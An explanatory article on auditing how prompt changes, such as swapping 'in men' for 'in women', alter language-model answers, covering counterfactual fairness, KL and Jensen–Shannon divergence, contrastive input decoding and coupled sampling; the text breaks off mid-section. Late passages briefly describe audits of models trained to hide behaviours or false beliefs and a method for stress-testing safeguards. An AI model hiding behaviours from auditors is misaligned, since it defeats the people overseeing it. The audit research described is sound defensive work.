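# Measuring How Changes to a Prompt Change the Free-Text Answers of Language Models

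## What is measured, and why free text makes it hard

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. People use such models to answer medical questions, draft letters and sort job applications, and auditors want to know how much the answers depend on details of the prompt. An auditor usually tests this by writing two versions of the prompt with one deliberate change between them, running the model on both and comparing the results. The change is called a *perturbation*. Two prompts that the auditor intends to differ in only one attribute, such as the gender of a name, are called a *counterfactual pair*.

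When a model has to pick from a short list, such as approve or reject, its answers are easy to compare because the choice either changed or stayed the same. The share of cases in which it changed is the *flip rate*. Free-text answers are harder to compare because they don't come from such a list. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, illustrated the problem by adding "in men" or "in women" to a common consumer health question, "What happens if listeria is left untreated?" Listeria is a bacterium that people usually catch from contaminated food.

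Even without the added words, good answers to this question vary a lot. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) includes two. A physician wrote that most mild cases need no treatment and that severe ones can end in meningitis or septicaemia. Google's medical model Med-PaLM wrote a longer paragraph that covered soft cheeses, flu-like symptoms, brain infection and antibiotics. Neither answer mentioned pregnancy, but a sample answer in *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) listed pregnant women among the high-risk groups and named miscarriage and stillbirth. So an auditor who gets one answer for men and a different one for women has learned little about whether the added words caused the difference.

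### How a model writes an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary V. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in V a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

In this invented example, the vocabulary has only four tokens. The model has written "Without treatment, the infection can lead to" and is about to generate the next token.

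| Next token | Prompt says "in men" (P) | Prompt says "in women" (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| meningitis | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| sepsis | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| death | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| miscarriage | 0.01 | 0.20 |

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so it produces "meningitis" in both cases. *Temperature sampling* draws each token at random, with probability proportional to p(w)^(1/T), where p(w) is the model's original probability for token w and T is the temperature. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and lower values sharpen it, bringing sampling close to greedy decoding as T nears 0. At T = 0.5 the chance of "miscarriage" falls from 20% to about 12% in the women's column and from 1% to about 0.03% in the men's. An audit at a low temperature therefore measures something different from an audit at T = 1, and either may use different settings from the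 product that the public uses.

The probability of a complete answer y = (y₁, …, y_L) to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

The probabilities of all complete answers to a prompt x form the *output distribution*, written D(x). *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) defines a system's sensitivity to a perturbation as a non-negative discrepancy between D(x) and D(x′), where x′ is the altered prompt. An auditor wants to estimate this discrepancy. The definition does not specify which discrepancy to use, and much of the variety among methods comes from that choice and from the difficulty of estimating D.

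### Three reasons for changing a prompt

Replacing "in men" with "in women" changes a demographic attribute. Auditors make this change to test fairness, and in most settings they hope to see no difference in the answers, or at least none that leaves one group worse off.

Rewriting the question as "What are the effects of untreated listeria?" tests robustness. The change in wording should not matter, so any change in the content of the answer counts against the model. Rauba and colleagues warn that minor grammatical changes could lead to drastically different treatment plans for patients with nearly identical health records.

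Adding "in a patient who is 30 weeks pregnant" changes a fact that should matter, so an unchanged answer is a failure. This makes the addition a positive control. If a measure detects no change when the pregnancy is added, then a score of zero for men versus women is not reassuring, because either the model ignores such additions or the measure is not sensitive enough to detect how its answers change.

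The calculation is the same in every case, but whether a large difference is good or bad depends on what the auditor changed. Researchers have adapted tools from one use for another. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) treated swaps of identity words as a kind of adversarial example, a small input edit that robustness researchers use to fool classifiers. They then adapted a training method from robustness research to make a classifier's scores agree across swaps. Auditors also need results from one use to interpret another. For example, the effect of "in women" is hard to judge without knowing how much harmless rewording changes the same answer, which a paraphrase baseline measures.

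### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known formal standard for the demographic case comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair towards an individual, on their account, if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other observed facts about the person, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction the system would make if an intervention set A to the value a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

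P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides condition on the same facts, x and a, about the same person. To compute the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model, which consists of equations for how the attributes affect one another and unobserved background factors U. The analyst infers the likely U from what is known about the person, sets A to a′, and works out what the other variables and the prediction would have been.

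The test therefore keeps fixed only the things that do not depend causally on the attribute, rather than everything else. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour, without using race, still charges that group more. This pricing fails the test because if the driver's race had been different, the colour of the car would have been different too. Looser statements of the idea blur this distinction. For example, the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says that a loan decision should not change with the applicant's race or gender "provided all other attributes remain constant".

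A prompt swap is a more modest operation because it only edits words and involves no causal model of a person. Garg and colleagues named the matching standard *counterfactual token fairness*. A classifier f meets it if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x′ made by swapping one identity term in x for another, where the auditor sets the tolerance ε. Their motivating case was a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They point out that replacing a word is a well-defined intervention, whereas it may make little sense to speak of changing a person's race together with everything connected to it. But swapping the name on a CV leaves the address, school and employment gaps unchanged, so a model can pass the test and still discriminate on the basis of those details.

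Free text has no single score f(x) to compare, so the natural counterpart of f(x) = f(x′) is equality of the output distributions, D(x) = D(x′). Kusner's condition also compares distributions, but the randomness in them comes from uncertainty about a person's background, while in a language model it comes from sampling tokens.

The standard applies to individuals, so a comparison of group averages can miss violations of it. Suppose an auditor runs 100 patient descriptions in a male and a female version. The switch to female removes the advice to see a doctor today from 15 answers and adds it to 15 others. Men and women receive the advice equally often, so the group averages show no difference, yet the flip rate is 30%. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes a measure of such individual changes, the Unfairness Score, which is the fraction of individuals whose predicted label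 would change if their demographic information were different.

### When the answer ought to change

Listeria is a good example because sex is relevant to it. According to *Symptoms of Listeria Infection*, a page from the US public health agency CDC, an infection in pregnancy is usually mild for the woman but usually leads to miscarriage, stillbirth, premature delivery or a life-threatening infection of the newborn. Outside pregnancy, almost 1 in 6 people with invasive illness die. WHO, the United Nations health agency, estimates that pregnant women are about 20 times as likely as other healthy adults to catch the disease. An answer for women is better if it mentions miscarriage, but a rule requiring identical answers for men and women would penalise it for doing so.

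That does not justify every difference. Pregnancy is the medically relevant fact, and "in women" only suggests it. A woman who is not pregnant needs the warning about meningitis as much as a man does, so an answer that replaced it with a paragraph on pregnancy would leave out information she needs. No formula can determine which parts of the answer should stay the same, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide before the measuring starts.

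Garg and colleagues found the same difficulty in toxicity classification and called such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, unlike "That's so straight", so forcing a classifier to score them equally could hurt the more vulnerable group. They therefore focused the evaluation on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, hypothesizing that asymmetric pairs are rarer there. This heuristic is specific to toxicity classification and does not transfer to medicine.

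More recent work measures the ability to differentiate directly. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 are based on the idea that groups should be treated the same. They then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer singles out a group in half the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half. One legal question asks which item a clothing store that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The correct choice is the baseball cap, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious dress such as a hijab.

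Two scores summarise the results. Let A be the number of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group, B the number on which it picks the wrong group, and C the number on which it treats both alike. Let D and E count the questions calling for equal treatment on which the model singles out one group or the other. Then

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)  and  CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

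DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model correctly identifies. CtxtAware is the number of correct distinctions the model makes, divided by the total of its correct and unwarranted distinctions. Random guessing scores 1/3 on each. A model that treats everyone alike on every question scores 0 on DiffAware, although it would pass any test that only checks whether the output stayed the same.

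In tests run in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to be unbiased lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. One model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to be fair, it said that neither sex was.

Those models are old now, and the explanation is disputed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value-based benchmarks in the set. They had each model first decide whether the situation warrants different treatment, then answer the question. This gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They interpret this to mean that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on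 equal treatment when they have to do everything in one step. The first step could instead simply nudge the model towards making distinctions, though giving the models only definitions of the two principles worked less well almost everywhere. Their explanation is also incomplete, because giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final decisions. For an auditor, an unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model judged sex to be irrelevant, since it may reflect a habit of equal treatment that a different prompt format would break.

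These results all come from multiple-choice questions. For long answers, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, had physicians and health equity experts rate pairs of answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 for bias. The two medical questions behind each pair differed in a patient's identity or other context, and the raters also judged whether the ideal answers would differ. When they thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers diverged. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the bias they reported had no clear relation to how similar the model's answers were. A score for how far two answers diverge is therefore informative about bias mainly when the answers should match.

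### One answer out of |V|^L

Pfohl and colleagues generated one answer per question, deterministically, and left repeated sampling for future work. This limitation is common, and the size of the output space makes it serious. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^L possible answers of length L. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, a length shorter than Med-PaLM's paragraph on listeria. No one can list all their probabilities, so every method has to work from a tiny selection.

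One greedy answer per prompt shows the auditor only a single point of each distribution. In the table above, that answer is the same for men and women, so comparing the answers misses the twentyfold rise in "miscarriage". Greedy decoding can also exaggerate differences. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 after one prompt and 0.40 and 0.41 after the other, the greedy answers differ at that token and may continue to differ to the end, even though the two distributions at that step are nearly equal. Yona and colleagues warn that comparing a few highly probable outputs "may only scratch the surface". Their method, contrastive input decoding, steers the model towards text that is likely after one prompt and less likely after the other.

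Taking one random sample per prompt has a different defect. A token drawn from the men's column and one drawn from the women's differ 67% of the time, but two tokens drawn from the men's column, with no perturbation, still differ 62% of the time, so seeing two different answers is almost no evidence of an effect. Rauba and colleagues make the same objection to the common practice of querying a model once before and once after a change. They propose drawing many answers to each prompt and using a permutation test to check whether the gap between the two sets of answers exceeds what chance would produce.

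Averages over larger samples vary too. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, generated 3,200 texts with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They measured how often stereotype keywords appeared in the texts about the worst-affected group. Changing only the random seed moved that rate between 9.4% and 12.5%. The type of prompt mattered more. The rate was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a personnel memo. Averaged over all prompt types, the four groups looked nearly identical.

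### Putting a number on the difference

Two standard measures of how far apart distributions are recur throughout this subject. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log₂( P(w) / Q(w) )

where the sum runs over all tokens w. It is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the token is under P than under Q. For the table, "meningitis" contributes nothing, because its probability is the same in both columns. The rest gives

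KL(P‖Q) = 0.30 · log₂(1.5) + 0.19 · log₂(1.9) + 0.01 · log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.31 bits

In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.65 bits, more than twice as much, because "miscarriage" is frequent under Q and nearly absent under P. This asymmetry is awkward when neither prompt is the natural reference. Worse, KL(Q‖P) is infinite if P gives zero probability to any answer Q can produce. An auditor who estimates probabilities by counting samples will run into this constantly, because any answer missing from the samples of P gets an estimated probability of zero.

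The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M)

Here M is 0.50, 0.25, 0.145 and 0.105 in the order of the table. The two terms are KL(P‖M) ≈ 0.119 and KL(Q‖M) ≈ 0.068, so the JSD is about 0.094 bits. It is symmetric, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. (With natural logarithms the ceiling is 0.69, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.)

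About four fifths of that 0.094 comes from "miscarriage", the one difference in the table with a good medical reason. The rest comes from "sepsis" and "death", whose shares fall when the prompt mentions women. The JSD cannot show whether that fall is a harmless side effect or means that women are less likely to be warned about these risks.

Both measures extend in principle from single tokens to whole answers, but a divergence between exact strings mixes differences in meaning with differences in phrasing. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A model that switched from one to the other would show a large divergence even though its advice had not changed. Auditors therefore usually sort answers into categories first, or score how similar they are in meaning, and compare the distributions of categories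 or scores. Merging answers into categories can lower the KL and the JSD but never raise them, so the divergence between categories can be zero even when the distributions of answers within them differ. The choice of categories thus determines which differences an audit can detect.

### Differences that are easily missed

- A shift below the top choice, like the rise of "miscarriage" from 1% to 20%, leaves the greedy answer exactly as it was.
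- A harmful answer that comes up once in 1,000 runs after one prompt, and never after the other, will be missing from a sample of 100 about nine times out of ten.
- Two answers can match in tone, length and confidence while only one of them mentions antibiotics, and a sentiment or toxicity score will rate them the same.
- Changes to individual answers can run in opposite directions and cancel out in the group averages, as with the 15 patients who lost the advice to see a doctor and the 15 who gained it.
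- A true gap of two percentage points between groups would disappear inside the three-point swing that a new random seed alone produced in the Qwen audit.

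## Decoding that contrasts the two inputs

Greedy decoding does not show the rise of "miscarriage" in the listeria table. Contrastive input decoding (CID), a method from Yona and colleagues, can make such a shift visible in the generated text. It continues one prompt, x, and at every step boosts tokens that are more likely after x than after the altered prompt x′ and suppresses tokens that are less likely. The auditor then swaps the prompts, runs the method again and compares the two continuations.

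### How the contrast works

Let y be the tokens generated so far. The model computes a next-token distribution for each prompt followed by y, and CID takes the difference for every token w:

Δ(w) = p(w | x, y) − p(w | x′, y)

It then reweights the distribution that belongs to x:

p̃(w) ∝ exp(λ · Δ(w)) · p(w | x, y)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all tokens turns it into probabilities. The auditor chooses λ, which sets the strength of the contrast. At λ = 0 the factor is 1 for every token, so decoding is ordinary. Higher values raise the weight of tokens with a positive Δ and lower the weight of those with a negative Δ, while a token that is equally likely after both prompts keeps its weight. At each step, Yona and colleagues discard all but the 50 most probable tokens, apply the contrast, and take the token with the highest p̃, as in greedy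 decoding.

In the listeria table, "miscarriage" has a Δ of 0.19 when x is the women's prompt, and it overtakes "meningitis" at λ ≈ 4.8. When the prompts are swapped, "sepsis" overtakes "meningitis" at λ ≈ 5.1. At λ = 6, the continuations would therefore begin with "miscarriage" for women and "sepsis" for men, the tokens with the largest Δ for each prompt.

CID adds each chosen token to both prompts before computing the next step. If each prompt had its own continuation, the two texts would diverge, and later differences would increasingly reflect what the model had already written rather than the perturbation.

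### A worked example

Yona and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "An aspiring doctor failed her final residency placement interview at a big hospital because" and the same prompt with "his" in place of "her". Under greedy decoding, Google's flan-T5-large (780 million parameters) wrote that the doctor was too nervous, whichever pronoun the prompt contained. At λ = 50, it wrote that the doctor wore the wrong outfit to her interview when the prompt contained "her", and that he lacked the required skills and experience when it contained "his".

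Some invented probabilities show how such a switch happens. Suppose that at the deciding step "nervous" has probability 0.60 after the "her" prompt and 0.62 after the "his" prompt, so its Δ is −0.02. "Outfit" has probabilities 0.05 and 0.005, so its Δ is 0.045. A third token, representing a rare and ugly reason, has 0.001 and 0.0001, so its Δ is 0.0009. The table gives exp(λΔ) · p for each token before rescaling.

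| λ | nervous | outfit | rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.00100 |
| 10 | 0.491 | 0.078 | 0.00101 |
| 38.2 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.00103 |
| 50 | 0.221 | 0.474 | 0.00105 |

At λ = 10 the output is still "nervous". A token with probability p₂ overtakes one with a higher probability p₁ when λ exceeds ln(p₁/p₂) / (Δ₂ − Δ₁), which here is ln(12) / 0.065, or about 38. An auditor who stopped at 10 would find no difference, and the method has no rule for when to stop increasing λ.

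Like "outfit", the rare token is ten times as likely after one prompt as after the other, yet at λ = 50 its weight has grown by less than 5%. This is because Δ is an absolute difference, so it can never exceed the token's own probability. At λ = 50 a token needs a Δ of about 0.014 to double its weight, which is impossible for any token with a probability below 1.4%. A larger λ doesn't help, because "outfit" has both the higher probability and the higher Δ, so it outweighs the rare token at every setting. CID therefore finds differences among moderately likely continuations that greedy decoding hides, but it misses the rarest ones, which may include the most harmful.

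The doctor example also shows a side effect of adding the same tokens to both prompts. The model writes the pronoun itself, so when it continues the "her" prompt with "she", the "his" prompt becomes "his … interview … because she". From then on, CID compares an ordinary sentence with one whose pronouns clash, and part of Δ may come from that clash.

### Differences and ratios

Contrastive decoding was first a way to improve text, by favouring tokens that a strong model prefers more than a weak one does. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write it with a ratio in place of a difference:

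p̃(w) ∝ p(w) · ( p(w) / p′(w) )^β

Here p comes from the strong model, p′ comes from the weak one, and β sets the strength of the contrast. If the two prompts replaced the two models, "outfit" would overtake "nervous" at β ≈ 1.06. The rare token has the same ratio p/p′ as "outfit", so it would gain equally fast, by a factor of ten at β = 1. If the rare token's probability after x′ were 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, it would overtake "outfit" at β ≈ 1.7.

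Many differences between very small probabilities are noise, and taking ratios can magnify them. A token with a probability of one in a million after x and one in a billion after x′ is boosted a thousandfold at β = 1. O'Brien and Lewis therefore exclude any token less than α times as probable as the top one, usually with α = 0.1. In the worked example that cut-off is 0.06, which would remove "outfit" before the contrast began. Keeping "outfit" would require an α below 1/600. The filter suits someone who wants better text, but it removes the improbable tokens an auditor is looking for.

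### Names and failed interviews

To test CID on groups, Yona and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about a named software developer who failed an interview at a major tech company "because he" or "because she". The names were the ten most common male and ten most common female names in the United States, Mexico and Egypt. To compare two groups, they ran all 100 pairs of names. They counted the model's reason as biased if raters agreed it was based on a characteristic such as origin, religion, sex, disability, language or appearance.

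They tested flan-T5-large and GPT2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 774 million parameters. The table shows the biased share for each group when they contrasted that group with US men.

| Model and group | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, Egyptian men | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| T5, Mexican men | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| T5, US women | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| GPT2, each of these groups | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

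For US men, T5's share was zero throughout. With Egyptian names and λ = 10, T5's reasons included an "unnatural accent" and an "unresolved legal issue", neither of which appeared under greedy decoding. GPT2's answers showed bias even under greedy decoding, where its usual explanation for an Egyptian man's failure was that he was a Muslim, and for a US man's that he was too fat.

CID made GPT2 look less biased against US men. In the comparison with Egyptian men, the share of biased continuations for US men fell from 1.00 to 0.47 at λ = 10 and to zero at λ = 50, as reasons about poor coding replaced "too fat". This happened because the contrast suppresses whatever is at least as likely after the other prompt. Someone who read only the λ = 50 continuations would not learn that the model usually insulted US men too, so a report should show both the ordinary and the contrastive answers.

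The continuations that Yona and colleagues publish with their counts weaken the T5 result. At λ = 0 the second name in a pair has no influence, so the 100 pairs yield only ten distinct runs. The starting share of 0.10 comes from a single Egyptian name, for which T5 wrote that the person "had an unprofessional appearance". At higher λ the 100 pairs still reuse the same ten names per group, and the paper reports no confidence intervals.

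The other difficulty is how the reasons were rated. T5's most common reason under greedy decoding was "was too short", which it gave in 90 of 100 runs for US men and 80 for Egyptian men. The published shares are possible only if the raters did not count this as a judgement on appearance, although they did count GPT2's "too fat". If they had counted both, T5 would have started at 0.90 for both groups, and the contrast would have *lowered* the Egyptian share to 0.57. The gap between the groups at λ = 10 would remain, because almost none of the US reasons at that setting concern height, but the claim that T5 looks fair until CID exposes it would no longer hold. Yona and colleagues warn that the figures depend heavily on who does the judging.

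The fall from 0.45 to 0.36 at the highest setting is understandable, because a larger λ pushes the text towards what differs between the prompts, and that difference does not have to become more prejudiced as λ grows. At λ = 50, many Egyptian candidates had simply failed an exam, and half of the 100 continuations had wordings that appeared fewer than three times.

### The smallest λ that separates two answers

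Yona and colleagues also turned λ into a measure of how strongly a perturbation acts. They generated a continuation from each side of the contrast and scored how similar the two were in meaning. They did this with Sentence-BERT, which represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. They call the smallest λ that brings the similarity below a threshold τ, which they set at 0.85, λ*:

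λ* = min { λ : sim( x + CID(x; x′, λ), x + CID(x′; x, λ) ) < τ }

A low λ* indicates a strong effect, and at λ* = 0 the ordinary greedy answers already differ enough. The original prompt x is prepended to both continuations before they are compared, so the two texts share a long opening, and the continuations must differ considerably before the score drops below 0.85.

One of the prompts was "The boss told her she will not receive a promotion this year because". The alterations included a misspelt "recieve", a doubled letter, an extra comma, a synonym ("won't" for "will not"), mostly irrelevant additions, and changes of meaning. A subtle change of meaning replaced "a promotion" with "another promotion", and a drastic one removed the "not". If a model behaved as its users expect, typing errors, synonyms and irrelevant additions would have a high λ* and the drastic change a low one. But Yona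 and colleagues found that flan-T5-large was quite sensitive to purely syntactic alterations, such as the doubled letter and the comma. This is a reason to compare any effect of a changed name with a paraphrase baseline.

Like greedy decoding, the measure can exaggerate a tiny difference. If a small change reverses a near-tie between two tokens and the greedy answers end up with different meanings, λ* is 0, which indicates the strongest possible effect. The measure can also understate a large difference. Suppose a token's probability rises eightyfold, from 0.001 to 0.08, while the most likely token stays at 0.90 after both prompts. The first token overtakes the second only at λ ≈ 31, so λ* makes the effect look weak. A high λ* can therefore result from a very likely top token as well as from a harmless perturbation. The similarity falls as λ increases when averaged over 100 perturbations,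 but for a single pair it may drop below the threshold and rise again.

### Would the model ever write it?

A CID continuation is sampled from p̃, a distribution that no user of the model samples from. In the worked example, "outfit" is twice as likely as "nervous" at λ = 50, but a user sampling at a temperature of 1 would see "outfit" only 5% of the time. The gap widens quickly over a whole sentence. If a continuation contains two unlikely words, each with a 5% chance, the model would ordinarily produce it about once in 400 runs. With a third such word, it would do so about once in 8,000.

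An auditor can check with little computation how likely a continuation is under ordinary decoding by multiplying its ordinary token probabilities, once for each prompt. Yona and colleagues publish the continuations without these probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether the remark about an accent that made an applicant "look like an immigrant" has a probability of one in twenty or one in a million. They argue that even subtle differences matter because a malicious user might deliberately amplify them. They also caution against treating the absence of biased continuations as proof that a model is fair.

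Later work on a closely related method shows how far amplification can distort frequencies. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) contrasts a model before and after a round of training, given the same prompt. It works on logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities:

amplified = after + α · (after − before)

One experiment used a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 runs, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised that to once in 30. Across different mixtures of good and bad advice, the increase ranged from 10-fold to 300-fold, so dividing an amplified rate by a constant does not recover the real one. In another experiment, a model 5% of the way through a stage of reinforcement learning refused a harmful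 request in all 50,000 runs without amplification. With amplification, it complied once in 25 runs, four times as often as the fully trained model later did. Goodfire presents the method as a detector of undesired behaviour that overestimates its frequency, so measuring real frequencies requires other techniques.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) offers the best answer so far to the worry that amplified text is an artefact. Its method, WILT, revises an auditor's prompts over several rounds while shifting the target model's logits towards an unwanted behaviour, and records each output's probability under the unshifted model. Across four models and eight behaviours, it drew out more of the behaviour than the standard auditing pipeline in 30 of 32 combinations, and it could do so without making the outputs less probable than the standard pipeline's. The standard pipeline reached the same level after many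 more samples, which suggests that steering mostly found existing behaviour sooner rather than creating it. WILT searches for one kind of behaviour at a time and does not compare two prompts, but reporting each continuation's probability under ordinary decoding would address the same worry about CID.

### Contrasts between prompts since 2023

The models in the 2023 experiments were small even for their time, so results about them are weak evidence about current systems. The same arithmetic works with any model that exposes its token probabilities, but later researchers have mostly used it for other purposes. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the purpose of contrastive decoding as improving output. *PromptCD* (2026) steers a model by contrasting a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it.

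Personalisation is the application closest to CID. In *Context Steering*, He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) use the ratio formula to amplify the effect of a statement about the user, such as "I am a toddler", by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. They report numerical problems once the strength reaches about 4. They also observe that adding "I am of low STEM proficiency" to a prompt makes all talk of science and technology more likely, whatever the level, because it introduces the subject. Contrasting it with "I am of high STEM proficiency" cancels that effect and leaves the difference in proficiency. By the same logic, a counterfactual pair that contrasts "in women" with "in men" is cleaner than one that contrasts "in women" with no mention of sex.

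He and colleagues also run the calculation backwards, from a finished text to the context that best explains it. Given a hateful tweet, they find which of two or three implied statements, used as context, makes the tweet's words most probable. With Llama-2-7B, this method picked the right statement for 82% of tweets about Black people, compared with 50% when a language model classified the tweets directly and 88% for human raters. For tweets about immigrants, the method scored 47%, direct classification 37% and human raters 64%. For tweets about Muslims, the method had no advantage over direct classification (60.5% against 62%). An auditor could use the same method to infer which group an answer seems to address, but its accuracy varies so much that a single result would be unreliable.

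Most audits that use contrastive decoding compare models rather than inputs. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) contrasts a narrowly fine-tuned model with its base model to recover, word for word, facts that researchers had planted in training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) applies a similar contrast to 56 models that researchers had trained to hide one of 14 behaviours. When the base model is unavailable, the method contrasts the suspect model with a reference that has been given a safety prompt, which is close to contrasting two inputs. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) varies the input and amplifies the difference between answers that follow two contrasting lines of reasoning. However, it aims to stress-test a model's safeguards, and adding lines of reasoning alters the input much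 more than changing a name does.

### Reading the probabilities without generating text

Several recent researchers inspect the probabilities directly instead of generating amplified text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diff Mining* why this can work better. If a relevant token is very improbable, the amplification needed to make it appear may also make the text incoherent. They run a fine-tuned model and its base model on 1,000 fixed passages, record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the first 30 positions, and count which tokens recur. For a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then hide them, the resulting list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" pointed to the belief that automated graders prefer recipes containing it. The same count would work for one model with two different prompts placed before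 the same passages, though Kocher and colleagues tested it only between models. Because it uses logit differences, it would not overlook the rare token in the worked example.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distributions of an answer's first token with and without a hint of the user's identity in the prompt. In the high-divergence cases that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the divergence, and most were the beginnings of words associated with that identity. A list of 20 tokens is short enough to read, which makes it a practical summary of a large shift. However, it has the same limitation as CID. It would seldom include a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, because that rise adds only about 0.0003 bits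 to the divergence.

When auditors know in advance what they are looking for, they can measure it directly. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gives a model a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." and adds up the probabilities of female and of male words as the next token. It then compares the balance between the two with the balance after a control sentence. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) computes the log-probability of a whole phrase at a fixed point in the answer, once with a trigger document in the prompt and once with a clean one, and averages the difference over many pairs. According to the paper, the effects are weak, so counting how often the phrase appears in generated text would take many samples per question. In the listeria case, an auditor could score "it can cause miscarriage" after both prompts. This method detects even very small probabilities, but only for the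 wording tested, and it misses any difference the auditor did not anticipate.

Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, combine open search with this kind of scoring in a tool called TreeTracer. It fills a gap in a prompt with words from two groups, such as male and female names, and generates hundreds of answers by temperature sampling. For each word in the resulting answers it then computes the average probability after the prompts of either group, P_A and P_B, even if one group's answers never contained the word. The result is a split ratio:

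R = P_A / (P_A + P_B)

In the illustration, "she" has an average probability of 0.70 after sentences about nurses and receptionists and 0.10 after sentences about doctors and mechanics, so R is 0.875. In a case study, the open model Apertus-8B completed a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become, with 15 names per group and 15 samples per name. "Lawyer" split almost evenly, with 48.7% for female names, while "doctor" leaned towards male names (59.3%) and "teacher" towards female names (60.2%).

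A split ratio does not show how large the two probabilities are. Probabilities of 0.0007 and 0.0001 also give 0.875, so an auditor needs the raw values as well. Sampling limits the search, because a word that appears in none of the sampled answers gets no score. Pelossi and colleagues acknowledge that the tool does not test whether small changes elsewhere in the prompt, such as punctuation, would affect the results as much as the names do.

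All of these techniques need token probabilities, and CID also needs a way to force the same words into both answers. They cannot be used with an interface that returns only text, and an interface that returns probabilities for only the top few tokens omits the part of the distribution where they are most useful. *What's the Difference?* (2025) works from text alone, searching two sets of sampled answers for words and short patterns that are systematically more common in one set. The researchers tested such searches on texts in which they had planted differences, such as a swapped pronoun. These searches can find only differences that are frequent enough to appear in the samples.

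## Sampling both inputs with the same random numbers

To compare the answers that users would see, an auditor has to sample them, but two random draws often differ even when the prompt has not changed, as the listeria table showed. *Coupled sampling* removes much of this variation by generating the answers to both prompts with the same random numbers. Identical prompts would then produce identical answers, so any difference between the answers should come from the change in the prompt.

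### The Gumbel-max method

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used the Gumbel-max method, which keeps chance separate from the model's probabilities. At each step it generates a random number U(w) for every token w in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

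next token = argmax over w of [ ln p(w) + U(w) ]

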